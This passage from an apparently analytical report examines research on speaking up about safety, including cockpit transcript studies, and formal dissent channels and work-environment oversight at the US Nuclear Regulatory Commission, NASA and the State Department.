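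Combining real disagreement with an assigned devil's advocate may work better when a group has to decide repeatedly. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives several times. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it, fell in groups that had both kinds of dissent. Perhaps the formal role made it easier for members who already disagreed to keep saying so. NASA's six successive waivers for the shuttle's booster seals were a similar series of decisions.

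### Speaking up to the person in charge

The students choosing a pilot knew that their task was to share information, but people at work often have to interrupt someone who hasn't asked for their opinion. *Walking the Plank* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) describes a laboratory version of that situation. The researchers invited 129 people to a supposed study of creativity, which involved finding uses for a wooden plank and some blocks. The instructions warned 62 of the participants that the plank could carry at most 45 kg, although it could in fact hold at least 125 kg. Later, a research assistant had each participant lay the plank across two chairs as a bench, then either prepared to sit on it or asked the participant to do so.

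Forty percent of the participants who had read the warning objected, compared with 20% of those who had not. Fifty of the 62 participants later gave estimates implying that the plank could not bear their weight, yet 29 of those 50 (58%) had said nothing. Four of the 12 whose estimates implied no danger had objected. Speaking up was therefore a poor guide to who thought the plank would break. However, the researchers inferred perceived danger from body weight and a questionnaire completed afterwards. They did not ask in this first study whether participants had been worried, so some of those who stayed silent may not have thought about the danger.

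Two smaller follow-up studies changed the set-up. In one, with 69 participants, signs that the assistant would react badly to an objection made no significant difference to how people behaved. In the other, with 75 participants, changing how risky the plank seemed did affect behaviour. Participants' reports of whether they had spoken up did not match what the researchers had observed, even though they were describing something that had just happened, whereas staff surveys ask people to remember much longer periods.

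Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) ran a randomized trial of how a surgeon's manner affects medical students' willingness to speak up. In a simulated operation, a surgeon following a script encouraged some of the 55 students to speak up and discouraged the rest. When the surgeon later did something unsafe, about 82% of the encouraged students challenged the surgeon, compared with about 30% of the others.

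In *Walking the Plank*, Noort and colleagues object that the trial did not establish whether the students had recognised the danger, so some who stayed silent may not have noticed it. That makes each group's percentage hard to interpret on its own, but it is less of a problem for the difference between them, because random assignment should have spread the more observant students evenly. In this trial, the researchers held the danger constant by having the surgeon make the same mistake each time, yet one group objected nearly three times as often as the other. This result fits Edmondson's explanation of error counts in nursing units.

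### What crews said before accidents

If silence in the cockpit were a major cause of air accidents, many recordings should contain no warning from the crew. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, checked this in transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, which killed 11,001 people and involved airlines from 42 countries. Research assistants went through 14,128 conversational turns (a turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks) and marked those in which a pilot or flight engineer raised a hazard.

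Crew members raised a hazard at least once in all but two of the accidents studied. One exception was the bombing of Air India flight 182, where the crew had nothing to warn each other about. On average, crews raised a hazard in about 14% of the speaking turns in a transcript.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of silence than it appears. The researchers counted captains' remarks as well as those of junior crew, and nearly any mention of a danger qualified, such as a co-pilot's remark about the "lot of birds here" before a US Air Force crash that killed 24 people. A crew with a burning engine will almost certainly mention the fire, even if a first officer kept quiet about the mistake that caused it. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 44% average from the earlier review of safety voice, because that average measures how often people voice their concerns, while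 this figure counts accidents in which anybody voiced at least one.

The accidents that crews prevented are missing from the sample, because airlines closely guard data on normal flights and close calls. Suppose 1,000 flights get into similar trouble, somebody speaks up on 900 of them, and speaking up cuts the chance of a crash from 10% to 2%. There would be 18 crashes after a warning and 10 without one. An investigator would find warnings in nearly two-thirds of the crashes, even though speaking up had prevented four-fifths of the crashes that would otherwise have happened on the 900 flights.

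### Safety listening

The same study looked at how crew members responded to each other's warnings. *Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) defines safety listening as the response to any voice that calls for action to prevent harm, and found 36 terms and definitions for it in different fields. Paul and colleagues likewise describe research on the relationship between speaker and recipient as fragmented.

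For each warning in the cockpit transcripts, the research assistants read the next three turns and scored the response:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate action | 2 |
| Verbal agreement or acknowledgment | 1 |
| No response | 0 |
| Disagreement or another negative reply | −1 |

The average response score was 0.89, close to the score for a verbal acknowledgment. In 82 accidents every scored response was favourable, while 33 accidents included repeated poor responses. Noort and colleagues write that crews often ignored or rejected concerns, which sounds more negative than these figures. But the average doesn't show how often crews acted on a warning. It would have been 1 if they had acted at once on half the warnings and ignored the other half.

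The scoring was also generous. Before the crash of Tower Air flight 41, the first officer doubted that the captain could do much of an engine run-up before takeoff. The captain agreed and said they would do the best they could, and the researchers cite this as an example of an affirmed concern. Other transcripts plainly show a failure to listen. A flight engineer on Kalitta flight 808 warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a strobe light near the runway, and the aircraft stalled. On Aeroflot flight 9981, a co-pilot asked to abandon a dangerous landing, but the captain asked why and agreed too late.

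Good listening could not have helped in every case. By the time the crew of SAS flight 751 recognised that their engines were failing, ice from the wings had already damaged the engines.

Poorer listening was associated with more damage to the aircraft, but the amount of speaking up had no significant relationship with damage. This is the study's best evidence that assessors may learn more from how people respond to objections than from counting them. However, the link between listening and damage was weak, explaining about 5% of the variation in damage. There was also little variation to explain, because 97% of the accidents substantially damaged or destroyed the aircraft. Crews who listened less well to each other also spoke up less. Noort and colleagues conclude that a poor response discourages further warnings, although some crews may have worked badly together from the start.

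Crews spoke up less in accidents after about 1981, when airlines began to introduce crew resource management, which trains crews to raise concerns and respond to them. The researchers report that listening improved over the same period, and suggest that people who get a proper answer don't need to repeat themselves. If so, fewer warnings could mean a better crew. The training may also have helped crews fix problems that somebody raised, which would have prevented some accidents and kept those flights out of the sample.

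The improvement in listening needs checking because its published statistics contradict each other. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2. The figures for the decline in speaking up are consistent.

Judging how managers respond to concerns has an advantage over asking whether they welcome them, since most would say yes. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) examined responses in aviation and argue for assessing how far listeners engage with a concern instead of what attitudes they hold. The London School of Economics has published a rating tool for this purpose, called EARS, and suggests using it to compare how people respond before and after training. Such a tool can only rate responses to concerns that people raise, so it cannot reveal much about an organization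 where everybody has stopped speaking up.

### From minutes to months

The finding about hidden information probably carries over best to organizations. Large organizations divide knowledge among departments far more thoroughly than an experimenter can divide it among three students, and disagreement gives people a reason to compare what they know. Organizations also have time to find out things nobody knew at the start. The student groups had only what they remembered about four candidates, whereas an engineer's objection can lead to a new test.

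The students all had a reason to pick the best pilot, though, because a correct choice entered them in a draw for music vouchers. A manager with a delivery date to meet may have other interests, as Dekker and Nyce would point out, and might only learn from longer discussion how to answer the objection in public.

Fear probably matters more over months than it did in the laboratory. People in the plank study could offend the research assistant and go home, but an employee has to keep working with the same boss, and colleagues watch what happens to the first person who objects. The null result for a hostile assistant is therefore weak evidence that hostile managers do no harm.

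Prolonged disagreement does harm that a single discussion cannot reveal. A group that gains from one argument over a pilot might be exhausted by repeated arguments over a budget. De Dreu and Weingart cite studies in which teams with more conflict were less productive and less satisfied, although they also cite work suggesting that a little conflict can help.

Listening is also harder to score in an organization than in a cockpit. A cockpit crew may have time for only three conversational turns, but an objection to a valve design could reasonably take three months of testing to answer. An assessor who looked only at the first reply would give full marks to a manager who thanked the engineer and then cancelled the tests.

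## Formal dissent channels and confidential reporting

Formal dissent channels create a written record of the objection, the review and the reasons for the decision. This record makes it easier to catch a manager who thanks an engineer and then cancels the tests. One of the best documented channels belongs to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. The channel handles disagreements among NRC staff, for example when an inspector thinks the agency has been too lenient. Plant workers raise concerns with the NRC through a separate system.

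### The NRC's two procedures

The NRC wants staff to talk to their supervisor about a disagreement first. The directive for its main dissent procedure (NRC, 2023) sets no time limit on these talks and requires no written record.

If talking fails and the disputed document is still a draft, an employee who helped write or review it can file a non-concurrence. The employee explains the objection on a form, and a senior manager evaluates it with help from a coordinator, who documents the outcome. Under the NRC's instructions, the evaluator is normally the manager who is about to sign the document, unless that manager is the employee's immediate supervisor or too junior. The evaluator may therefore have a stake in whether the objection succeeds.

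Once the agency has adopted a position, any employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. The 2023 directive sets out these steps:

1. The employee submits a form that identifies the position, explains the disagreement and its importance for safety, and may suggest reviewers.
2. A program manager checks that the subject qualifies and may try to broker an informal settlement.
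3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three experts, including one of the employee's suggestions if there were any. Panel members should have no authority over the employee and, where possible, no part in the disputed position.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and writes a report. The goal for this stage is 75 business days.
5. The head of the office that took the disputed position normally makes the decision and gives written reasons. The panel's advice is not binding.
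6. An employee who is dissatisfied can appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official. Contractors cannot appeal.

The case file contains the objection, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal, and the NRC keeps it for 30 years. Employees can ask for the file to be made public, but managers decide whether to release it. With the whole file, an assessor could compare the advice of a fairly independent panel with the decision of someone whose office the objection challenged. Employees can hide their identity by having a manager file for them, though the procedure does not accept fully anonymous opinions.

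### Three disputes and how long they took

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures. After a new fault was found nearby, the plant's owner calculated that three local faults could produce shaking above one of the earthquake limits in the plant's licensing documents. The NRC accepted the plant as safe because engineers had already analysed it for stronger shaking from another fault. Peck thought this analysis did not meet the terms of the license and that the reactors should shut down until the owner resolved the discrepancy.

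Peck's non-concurrence on an inspection report did not change the NRC's position, so he filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. A panel reviewed it, the office director rejected it in May 2014, and the executive director rejected his appeal that September. Because Peck got a technical review, written reasons and an appeal, the NRC resolved his dissent instead of merely overruling it. The lack of a damaging earthquake since then is almost no evidence about who was right, because such earthquakes would be rare whichever side was right.

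Peck's case took about fourteen months. An earlier opinion concerned the NRC's process for closing Generic Safety Issue 191, the danger that debris could block emergency cooling after a pipe break. The employee filed it on 6 October 2008, and Leeds appointed three reviewers on 4 November (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, 2008). Papers that the NRC (2010) released show that the appeal was still in progress the following July.

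Such delays can make a review useless. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The license allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the decision. The 2023 directive's goal for a decision is 135 business days, or more than six months, so even a review that met this goal would have finished long after the 62 days ended.

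### Filings from 2014 to 2018

The agency gave yearly totals in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), dated 31 August.

| Year | Differing professional opinions | Non-concurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015 | 1 | 13 |
| 2016 | 4 | 22 |
| 2017 | 11 | 16 |
| 2018, to August | 4 | 4 |

These figures count cases opened and don't show how many changed a decision. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, found that the agency's tracking systems could confirm complaints about slowness but had no data to test the other complaints, which included doubts about reviewers' independence and objectivity.

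Differing professional opinions rose from one to eleven in two years, but the agency's decisions did not necessarily worsen in proportion, because a single controversy such as Palo Verde can produce several filings. Senior managers and staff Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the numbers can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so they do not measure how well the procedures work.

### The 2018 reprisal study

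In 2010 the NRC's inspector general looked into claims that filing non-concurrences had hurt employees' performance ratings. In several instances, the rating fell right after the filing, but the inspector general could not establish that the filing caused the drop. Establishing this would have required knowing how often similar colleagues' ratings fell at the same time.

Renee Pedersen, who had managed both procedures for years, reviewed that audit, staff surveys and complaint records in a study that circulated inside the agency in January 2018. David Lochbaum, then at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, requested a copy. The NRC released a redacted version in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), dated 27 June. The table gives some of the survey results.

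| Share of NRC staff who agreed | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up | 45% (1998) | 77% (2015) |
| Truth can go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% (2015) |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% (2015) |
| Staff can raise concerns without fear of negative consequences | 65% (2016) | 69% (2017) |

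The long-term improvement in the first two rows had stalled by 2009. In 2015, about a third of staff believed that using the dissent procedures harmed careers, and about half did not know whether it did. About 62% were willing to use the procedures and about 15% were not. Of the unwilling, 82% (about 12% of all staff) gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that only 15% of staff were willing to file a differing professional opinion in 2009 and 2012. A rise from 15% in 2012 to 62% in 2015 is hard to believe. The unwilling share in 2015 was also 15%, so the earlier figure may be the unwilling share reported by mistake as the willing share. Or the surveys may have asked different questions.

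People who had used the procedures were more negative. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported on a survey in which three-quarters described poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities and 25% thought they had missed promotions. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. The first three figures are consistent with a group of only eight or sixteen people, so a few responses could have changed them considerably.

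Pedersen's study included two surveys of filers, but the NRC had invited so few people that it blacked out the results to protect their anonymity. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) includes an unredacted page from a confidential source. In the 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported a negative consequence. Lochbaum acknowledges that "every respondent" could mean one person, although the study refers to "submitters" in the plural. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer.

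Pedersen found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years, while 20% of staff in 2015 had heard of someone who suffered a negative reaction within the past year. Both figures could be right, because hundreds of employees can hear about the same case. But she also suggested that victims might not complain because they feared being disbelieved, ignored or retaliated against again. A low number of retaliation complaints, like a low number of safety concerns, could therefore mean either that there are few problems or that people aren't reporting them.

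Pedersen concluded that the data did not prove that reprisal was pervasive or that the NRC had a chilled work environment. Lochbaum concluded that the NRC did have one, because the agency's definition requires only that several people perceive a risk in speaking up. He is probably right about the definition, but almost any organization with thousands of employees would meet it, so it does little to distinguish a dangerous organization from an ordinary one.

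The study also found that the NRC had no specific policy on reprisal for differing views and that its anti-harassment policy did not cover such cases. Congress later required the agency to report on its response, which it did in the *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. By 2023 the NRC had adopted a procedure for handling allegations of retaliation over safety concerns.

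### Faster reviews

Harrison gathered more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. Employees who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases worried mostly about how much time the procedures took.

Recent reforms have mainly addressed the managers' concern. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to keep the effect of dissent on its schedules proportionate to the safety significance of the issue. Lutz and Cole (2025) made a similar recommendation in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* after a workshop and interviews with former NRC officials. Of the 26 former positions they list, 20 were commissioner or management posts, so Harrison's findings would predict the emphasis on efficiency.

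In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for reviewing differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences, which had taken 59 business days, now have a target of 11 to 15. Staff screen each case for safety significance, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and work on the review full time. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said reviews would remain as thorough. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences.

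The Palo Verde dispute shows why speed matters, and staff may be more willing to object if they get an answer while it can still affect the decision. But the new target gives the whole process less than a third of the time that the panel alone had under the 2023 goals. Screening is also a problem when the disagreement is about how serious a hazard is, because the screener has to take a position on that question before the full review begins. The NRC could check whether speed has made decisions worse by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of the fast ones without a deadline.

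In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) gave the NRC 15 days to provide information on its wider regulatory overhaul, including non-concurrences that staff had filed.

### NASA after Columbia

After the loss of Columbia, NASA gave engineering and safety specialists a line of authority separate from that of the managers responsible for a mission's budget and schedule, and its formal dissent process uses this separation. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or formally dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the dispute to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator. Unlike the NRC, NASA does not rely on a specially appointed review panel.

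NASA used these arrangements before launching the shuttle Discovery in July 2006. Its chief engineer and head of safety recommended against flying until engineers had dealt with foam that might break off the external tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their arguments and approved the launch. The two officials recorded their objections but did not try to block it, because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Unlike the objections raised before the Challenger launch, theirs reached the top of the agency, and everyone involved could explain why the launch went ahead. Discovery landed safely.

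The process did not prevent the hostility that investigators later found in the Starliner dispute. Harrison's comparison of dissent programs reports that NASA had an ombudsman and accepted anonymous submissions, but measured performance only through questions in its safety culture surveys. The Food and Drug Administration also relied on surveys, and its results improved after it made differing opinions more visible to staff.

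### The State Department's cable on Kabul

The State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971. Employees use it to send disagreements over foreign policy to the department's policy planning staff, who pass them to senior leaders, including the secretary of state, and prepare a reply.

On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul sent a cable through the channel warning that the Afghan capital could fall soon after American troops left at the end of August. They urged the department to speed up evacuations. The city fell sooner than they had warned, when the Taliban entered on 15 August, 33 days after the cable. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the cable and replied, and the day after it was sent the government announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans. Leaders therefore did not simply ignore the warning, but the flights moved only a small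 share of those eligible before the city fell.

The public learned of the cable from a newspaper, and a House committee had to subpoena it in 2023 before members could read a redacted copy. Blinken resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent. That fear is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning how often such warnings are right. Dramatic cables are more likely to leak, and some can never be checked. In a 2016 message, for example, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and nobody knows what would have happened if the administration had followed their advice.

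According to The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky*, the NRC publishes information on how often staff use its dissent channel, what they object to and how it resolves their objections, while the State Department does not.

### Confidential near-miss reporting

Near-miss reports, like the incident reports that hospitals collect, don't have to involve disagreement. The people who file them can remain unidentified because investigators are mainly interested in the event.

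The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash in 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA has run it since 1976.

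Pilots, controllers and others send safety reports to NASA, whose analysts can phone them for details before removing names. NASA returns the identifying part of the form to the sender and issues alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. It is hard to say how many accidents the reporting system has prevented, because it covered the whole country from the start, which left no comparison group, and aviation became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

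The Federal Railroad Administration began testing the Confidential Close Call Reporting System at a few sites in 2007, and this limited start makes the system easier to evaluate. Workers report to a neutral outside body, originally a federal statistics agency and later NASA. A team from the union, the railroad and the regulator then reviews the anonymized reports and recommends changes. The railroad agrees not to discipline workers for the qualifying events they report.

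Midterm results from one site showed a 31% increase in rail cars moved between incidents, or about 24% fewer incidents per car. This is more persuasive than a change in the number of reports because it does not depend on how willing workers are to report close calls. But it came from a single site, where other changes may have contributed. Disciplinary cases also fell sharply, but this is weaker evidence of safer work because it could follow directly from the promise not to punish people who report.

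An organization can have a good near-miss reporting system and still handle dissent poorly. Controllers at Washington's Reagan National Airport filed hundreds of safety reports, yet their proposals to move the helicopter route got no recorded answer. An assessor who finds a busy reporting system still has to check what happens when staff challenge a decision.

### Reading a channel's records from outside

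The number of formal objections depends on how many serious disagreements arise, how many of them staff settle informally, and how many of the rest staff are willing to file, so three agencies could each record four filings a year for different reasons.

| Agency | Serious disagreements | Settled informally | Left unsettled | Filed | Never filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff mostly agree | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
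| Informal talks work well | 80 | 76 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Staff are afraid | 80 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 36 |

Only the last agency has a problem, but its filings look like those of the others. An assessor could not tell the three cases apart from the NRC's records, because the NRC does not count informal settlements. The assessor could do so by picking recent decisions at random and asking the people who worked on them, in confidential interviews, whether they had disagreed and what they did about it.

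The share of objections upheld is also ambiguous. Frightened staff may file only when they are almost certain to win, which would raise it. Outsiders calculating it from the NRC's public case files would also miss cases that the employee or managers kept private. It would be more informative to look at how often decision-makers reject an independent panel's advice, and whether they address the panel's points in their written reasons.

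Time to decision is easy to measure, but it has to be judged against the urgency of the problem. Six months is too long for a review of a 62-day permit but might be reasonable for an earthquake analysis. Since the NRC's new targets took effect, a shorter average time mainly reflects the change in policy, so an assessor would have to read some decisions to learn whether the reviews got better or worse.

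Filers' later careers are the most direct evidence of reprisal that a channel could provide. An assessor could compare their ratings, promotions and departures with those of colleagues who had the same grade and similar ratings before the filing. But the NRC received only about 20 filings a year from 2014 to 2017. If 10% of comparable staff were promoted each year, about two of 20 filers would be expected to win promotion, but there would be a 12% chance that none did, even without retaliation. Pooling five years of cases would give a much clearer answer. It would also make it harder to identify individuals, a risk the NRC cited when it blacked out the results of its surveys of filers.

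## How the US nuclear regulator uses workers' concerns

Workers at American nuclear plants can take safety concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and since the 1990s the agency has used those concerns to judge whether a plant's staff feel free to speak up. This practice is probably the closest precedent for outsiders using dissent to assess an organization. The NRC can inspect plants that concern it, penalise their owners and check later how the plants performed.

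### Millstone and the 1996 policy

In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, objected to how it moved hot fuel into a storage pool during refuelling. He eventually went to the NRC, and in March 1996 Time magazine put him on its cover. By that spring all three of Millstone's reactors had shut down, and one never restarted.

In May 1996 the NRC issued a policy statement on workers' freedom to raise safety concerns. Callan (1997), in *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments*, repeats its definition of a safety conscious work environment. In such an environment, managers encourage employees to raise concerns, review them promptly, prioritise them by their importance for safety, resolve them, and tell the person who raised them the outcome. The definition therefore addresses workers' belief that speaking up is useless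 as well as their fear of doing so. Callan, then the NRC's most senior staff official, acknowledged that such an environment is not an enforceable requirement. The NRC can penalise a company for retaliating against a worker or leaving a defect unrepaired, but not for lacking a safety conscious work environment.

The NRC also appointed a group to review how the agency and the plant's owner had handled concerns at Millstone from 1985 to 1995. *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations* (Thompson, 1997) sets out the group's recommendations and the staff's replies. The group wanted NRC staff to stop treating allegations as a "necessary burden". It also warned them not to discount discrimination because many other employees had no complaint. In its experience, employees did not respond meaningfully to direct questions about their workplace, so it thought the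 NRC needed more sophisticated measures. The staff replied that they could track how often workers used each channel but did not believe anyone could measure trust in numbers. They agreed that inspectors should stop recording "no apparent chilling effect" at plants with discrimination claims pending.

### What the allegation counts showed

Thompson's staff examined five years of allegations at four of the five sites that had the most. They left out Millstone, which had the highest count, because it was already under close scrutiny. The average site had 10 allegations in fiscal year 1996.

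| Site | Allegations, 1992 | Allegations, 1996 | Events at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar, Tennessee | 64 | 32 | Construction ended and contractors left |
| Salem, New Jersey | 4 | 37 | Job cuts, new managers, a confirmed case of discrimination |
| San Onofre, California | 4 | 27 | 190 involuntary redundancies, difficult union talks |
| St. Lucie, Florida | 8 | 44 | 13% job cuts, equipment problems, new managers |

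Allegation counts clearly depend on more than danger. Thousands of workers at a construction site will make more allegations than the staff of a finished plant, and people who are losing their jobs have less reason to keep quiet. St. Lucie did have more equipment failures and human errors, but NRC inspectors who visited in May 1996 found that workers were not afraid to raise safety issues, even with the NRC. Harassment complaints there had not risen along with total allegations. One employee apparently went to the NRC about emergency planning because the company's own process was too slow.

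Thompson therefore suggested comparing the number of allegations the NRC receives with the number of concerns workers take to the plant's employee concerns program, an internal office that investigates concerns outside the line of command. If the program receives few concerns and the NRC receives many, workers may think the program is useless or be afraid to use it. If the program receives many and the NRC receives few, workers probably trust the program.

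This rule of thumb does not cover plants where both counts are high or both are low. The comparison could therefore miss the worst suppression, in which workers are afraid to use either channel.

The rule can also conflict with the trend in allegations. Salem's new program received 223 concerns in a little under two years, while the NRC received 50 allegations over roughly the same period. Allegations almost tripled in the last of those years, even though the ratio of more than four to one looks healthy under the rule. In December 1996 the NRC fined Salem's owner $80,000 for discriminatory acts in 1993 and 1994.

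Thompson proposed screening all sites twice a year and picking out those where the number of allegations exceeded some multiple of the average. For those sites, staff would find out who was complaining, whether the complaints came from one department, and how many concerns the plant's own program had received. They would present the results to senior managers before the NRC met to review plants' performance. A high count would lead to questions but would not by itself justify a penalty.

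### The plan for standard indicators

In February 1997 the NRC asked for comments on a list of signs that a plant's work environment was deteriorating, and on possible remedies, such as ordering the plant to hire independent surveyors. The signs included official findings of discrimination, a jump in harassment complaints, and a jump in technical allegations, particularly if workers were using the plant's own program for raising concerns less. Under the most contentious remedy, a worker who alleged retaliation would keep full pay and benefits while the company, and then the Department of Labor, investigated.

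The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected that the indicators would make the NRC's evaluations subjective. It argued that a mistaken verdict could hurt morale and convince workers that their managers were unfair, which would damage the openness the NRC wanted to protect. The Union of Concerned Scientists, usually a critic of the industry, also opposed the proposal. It thought the 1996 policy and consistent enforcement of existing rules were enough. One union local supported the proposal because it considered the existing rules inadequate.

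Callan recommended withdrawing the plan. He agreed that any single indicator was ambiguous, but said the staff had never meant to use one alone, and that several together could show a problem. He still wanted the NRC to watch for trends, because stepping in early would take less effort than repairing a workplace where people had already stopped raising concerns. After 1997 the NRC therefore relied on its staff's judgment instead of a formula. This avoids penalising a plant for one odd number, but outsiders can't check whether the agency treats similar plants alike.

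### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water. Until then, the NRC had rated the plant as needing only routine inspection.

Physical signs of the leak had been visible for years. Photographs from the 2000 refuelling showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and staff had been replacing air filters clogged with corrosion products as often as every other day. McKenna (2023) recounts in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* that an NRC task force traced the damage partly to the environment for raising concerns and to the lack of a questioning attitude. The agency already had guidance for inspecting plants' concerns programs and work environments, but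 inspectors using it had not identified these problems.

The task force wrote its report after the damage was known, so hindsight may have influenced its view of the culture. But if staff were not asking questions about the rust, an inspector may have had few objections to find. Counting allegations or retaliation complaints is a poor way to detect that kind of failure. Asking several workers separately about the clogged filters might have revealed more.

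### Inspections, letters and culture assessments

The NRC now rates plants through its Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors grade each significant fault they find by its risk: green for very low, then white, yellow and red. These findings and a set of performance measures place each plant in a column. Plants in Column 1 get routine inspections, and those in Column 4 have multiple or repeated serious problems. (Column 5 is for unacceptable performance.)

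After Davis-Besse, the Commission told its staff in 2004 to give safety culture more weight but not to survey plant workers. From 2006, inspectors instead labelled each finding with its main cultural cause, if it had one. The labels fall into three areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and the safety conscious work environment. Fear of speaking up is hard to detect by inspecting equipment and records, and according to McKenna, inspectors used labels from the third area only three times between 2007 and 2021, at Peach Bottom, Watts Bar and Wolf Creek.

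The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets most of its information about workers' fear of speaking up from allegations. When an allegation suggests such fear, the agency can send inspectors trained in safety culture to interview staff. If they find that a group of workers is reluctant to raise concerns, the NRC can publish a chilled work environment letter, in which it asks the company to find the causes and explain how it will correct them.

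The NRC reserves full culture assessments for plants whose performance has already declined. They are required in Column 4 and possible in Column 3. Its procedure, revised in April 2025, requires at least two assessors to examine each cultural trait independently, using at least two methods. The assessors interview staff individually or in randomly chosen groups, watch meetings and work, and reconstruct how the plant handled past events. They also read at least a year of allegations, along with minutes, performance reviews and the rules for managers' bonuses. Poor morale or an unpopular manager doesn't count against a plant unless it weakens safety culture.

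This procedure is the NRC's best answer to the criticism that such assessments are subjective. The assessors still use judgment, but the result doesn't depend on any single interviewer or questionnaire. However, the procedure is expensive, and the NRC already knows something is wrong by the time a plant qualifies for it.

### Watts Bar and Palisades

Chilled work environment letters can come earlier, but they may still follow a known problem. In November 2015, operators at Watts Bar lost control of the water level in part of the cooling system while restarting Unit 1. In March 2016, the NRC sent the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), such a letter about the plant's operations department. Operators did not feel free to raise concerns and felt that managers outside the control room were unduly influencing them.

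TVA's inspector general found in 2017 that the company's response had been inadequate. That July, the NRC ordered TVA to improve how it protected employees who raised concerns. In November 2020, the NRC proposed fining TVA about $900,000 for the 2015 startup and for giving inaccurate information about it. McKenna cites ten NRC inspection reports and orders on the plant's work environment, issued from 2016 to 2021.

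The letter came four months after the startup, too late to warn of it, but more than four years before the penalties. Operators' accounts of pressure gave the NRC grounds to act while it was still investigating. The absence of a serious accident at the plant doesn't show that the letter was a false alarm, because the company may have become safer in response to it.

The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in 2022, and its owner, Holtec, is preparing to make it the first American reactor to return from decommissioning. In the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter and inspection report dated 13 October, inspectors found no violations of NRC requirements. They found that most staff felt free to speak, but that the work environment was chilled in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance. Managers already had information about the problem in the plant's own records, but their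 response had not worked. The NRC asked Holtec to have independent specialists evaluate the work environment, including whether the problem extended to other departments. Because the letter came before the reactor started operating, Palisades offers a chance to see what follows such an early letter.

The agency said it remained confident that the restart would not suffer, partly because the plant independently verifies its work and supervisors oversee it. That reasoning is less convincing because the affected departments were quality assurance, whose staff are supposed to tell other departments when their work falls short, and supply chain, which buys the plant's parts.

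Fuel loading stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position, but no public information connects this to either department. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported on 30 November that loading was complete. Even if the restart goes badly, one plant is too little evidence to judge how well such letters predict trouble.

### The Idaho study

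Joe and Blackwood of Idaho National Laboratory tested for the NRC whether allegations were statistically related to how well people at the plants did their jobs (*An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, 2006). They measured the safety conscious work environment by yearly allegation counts from 64 sites for 2001 to 2004, and human performance by the number of problems, such as mistakes by staff, recorded in an NRC database.

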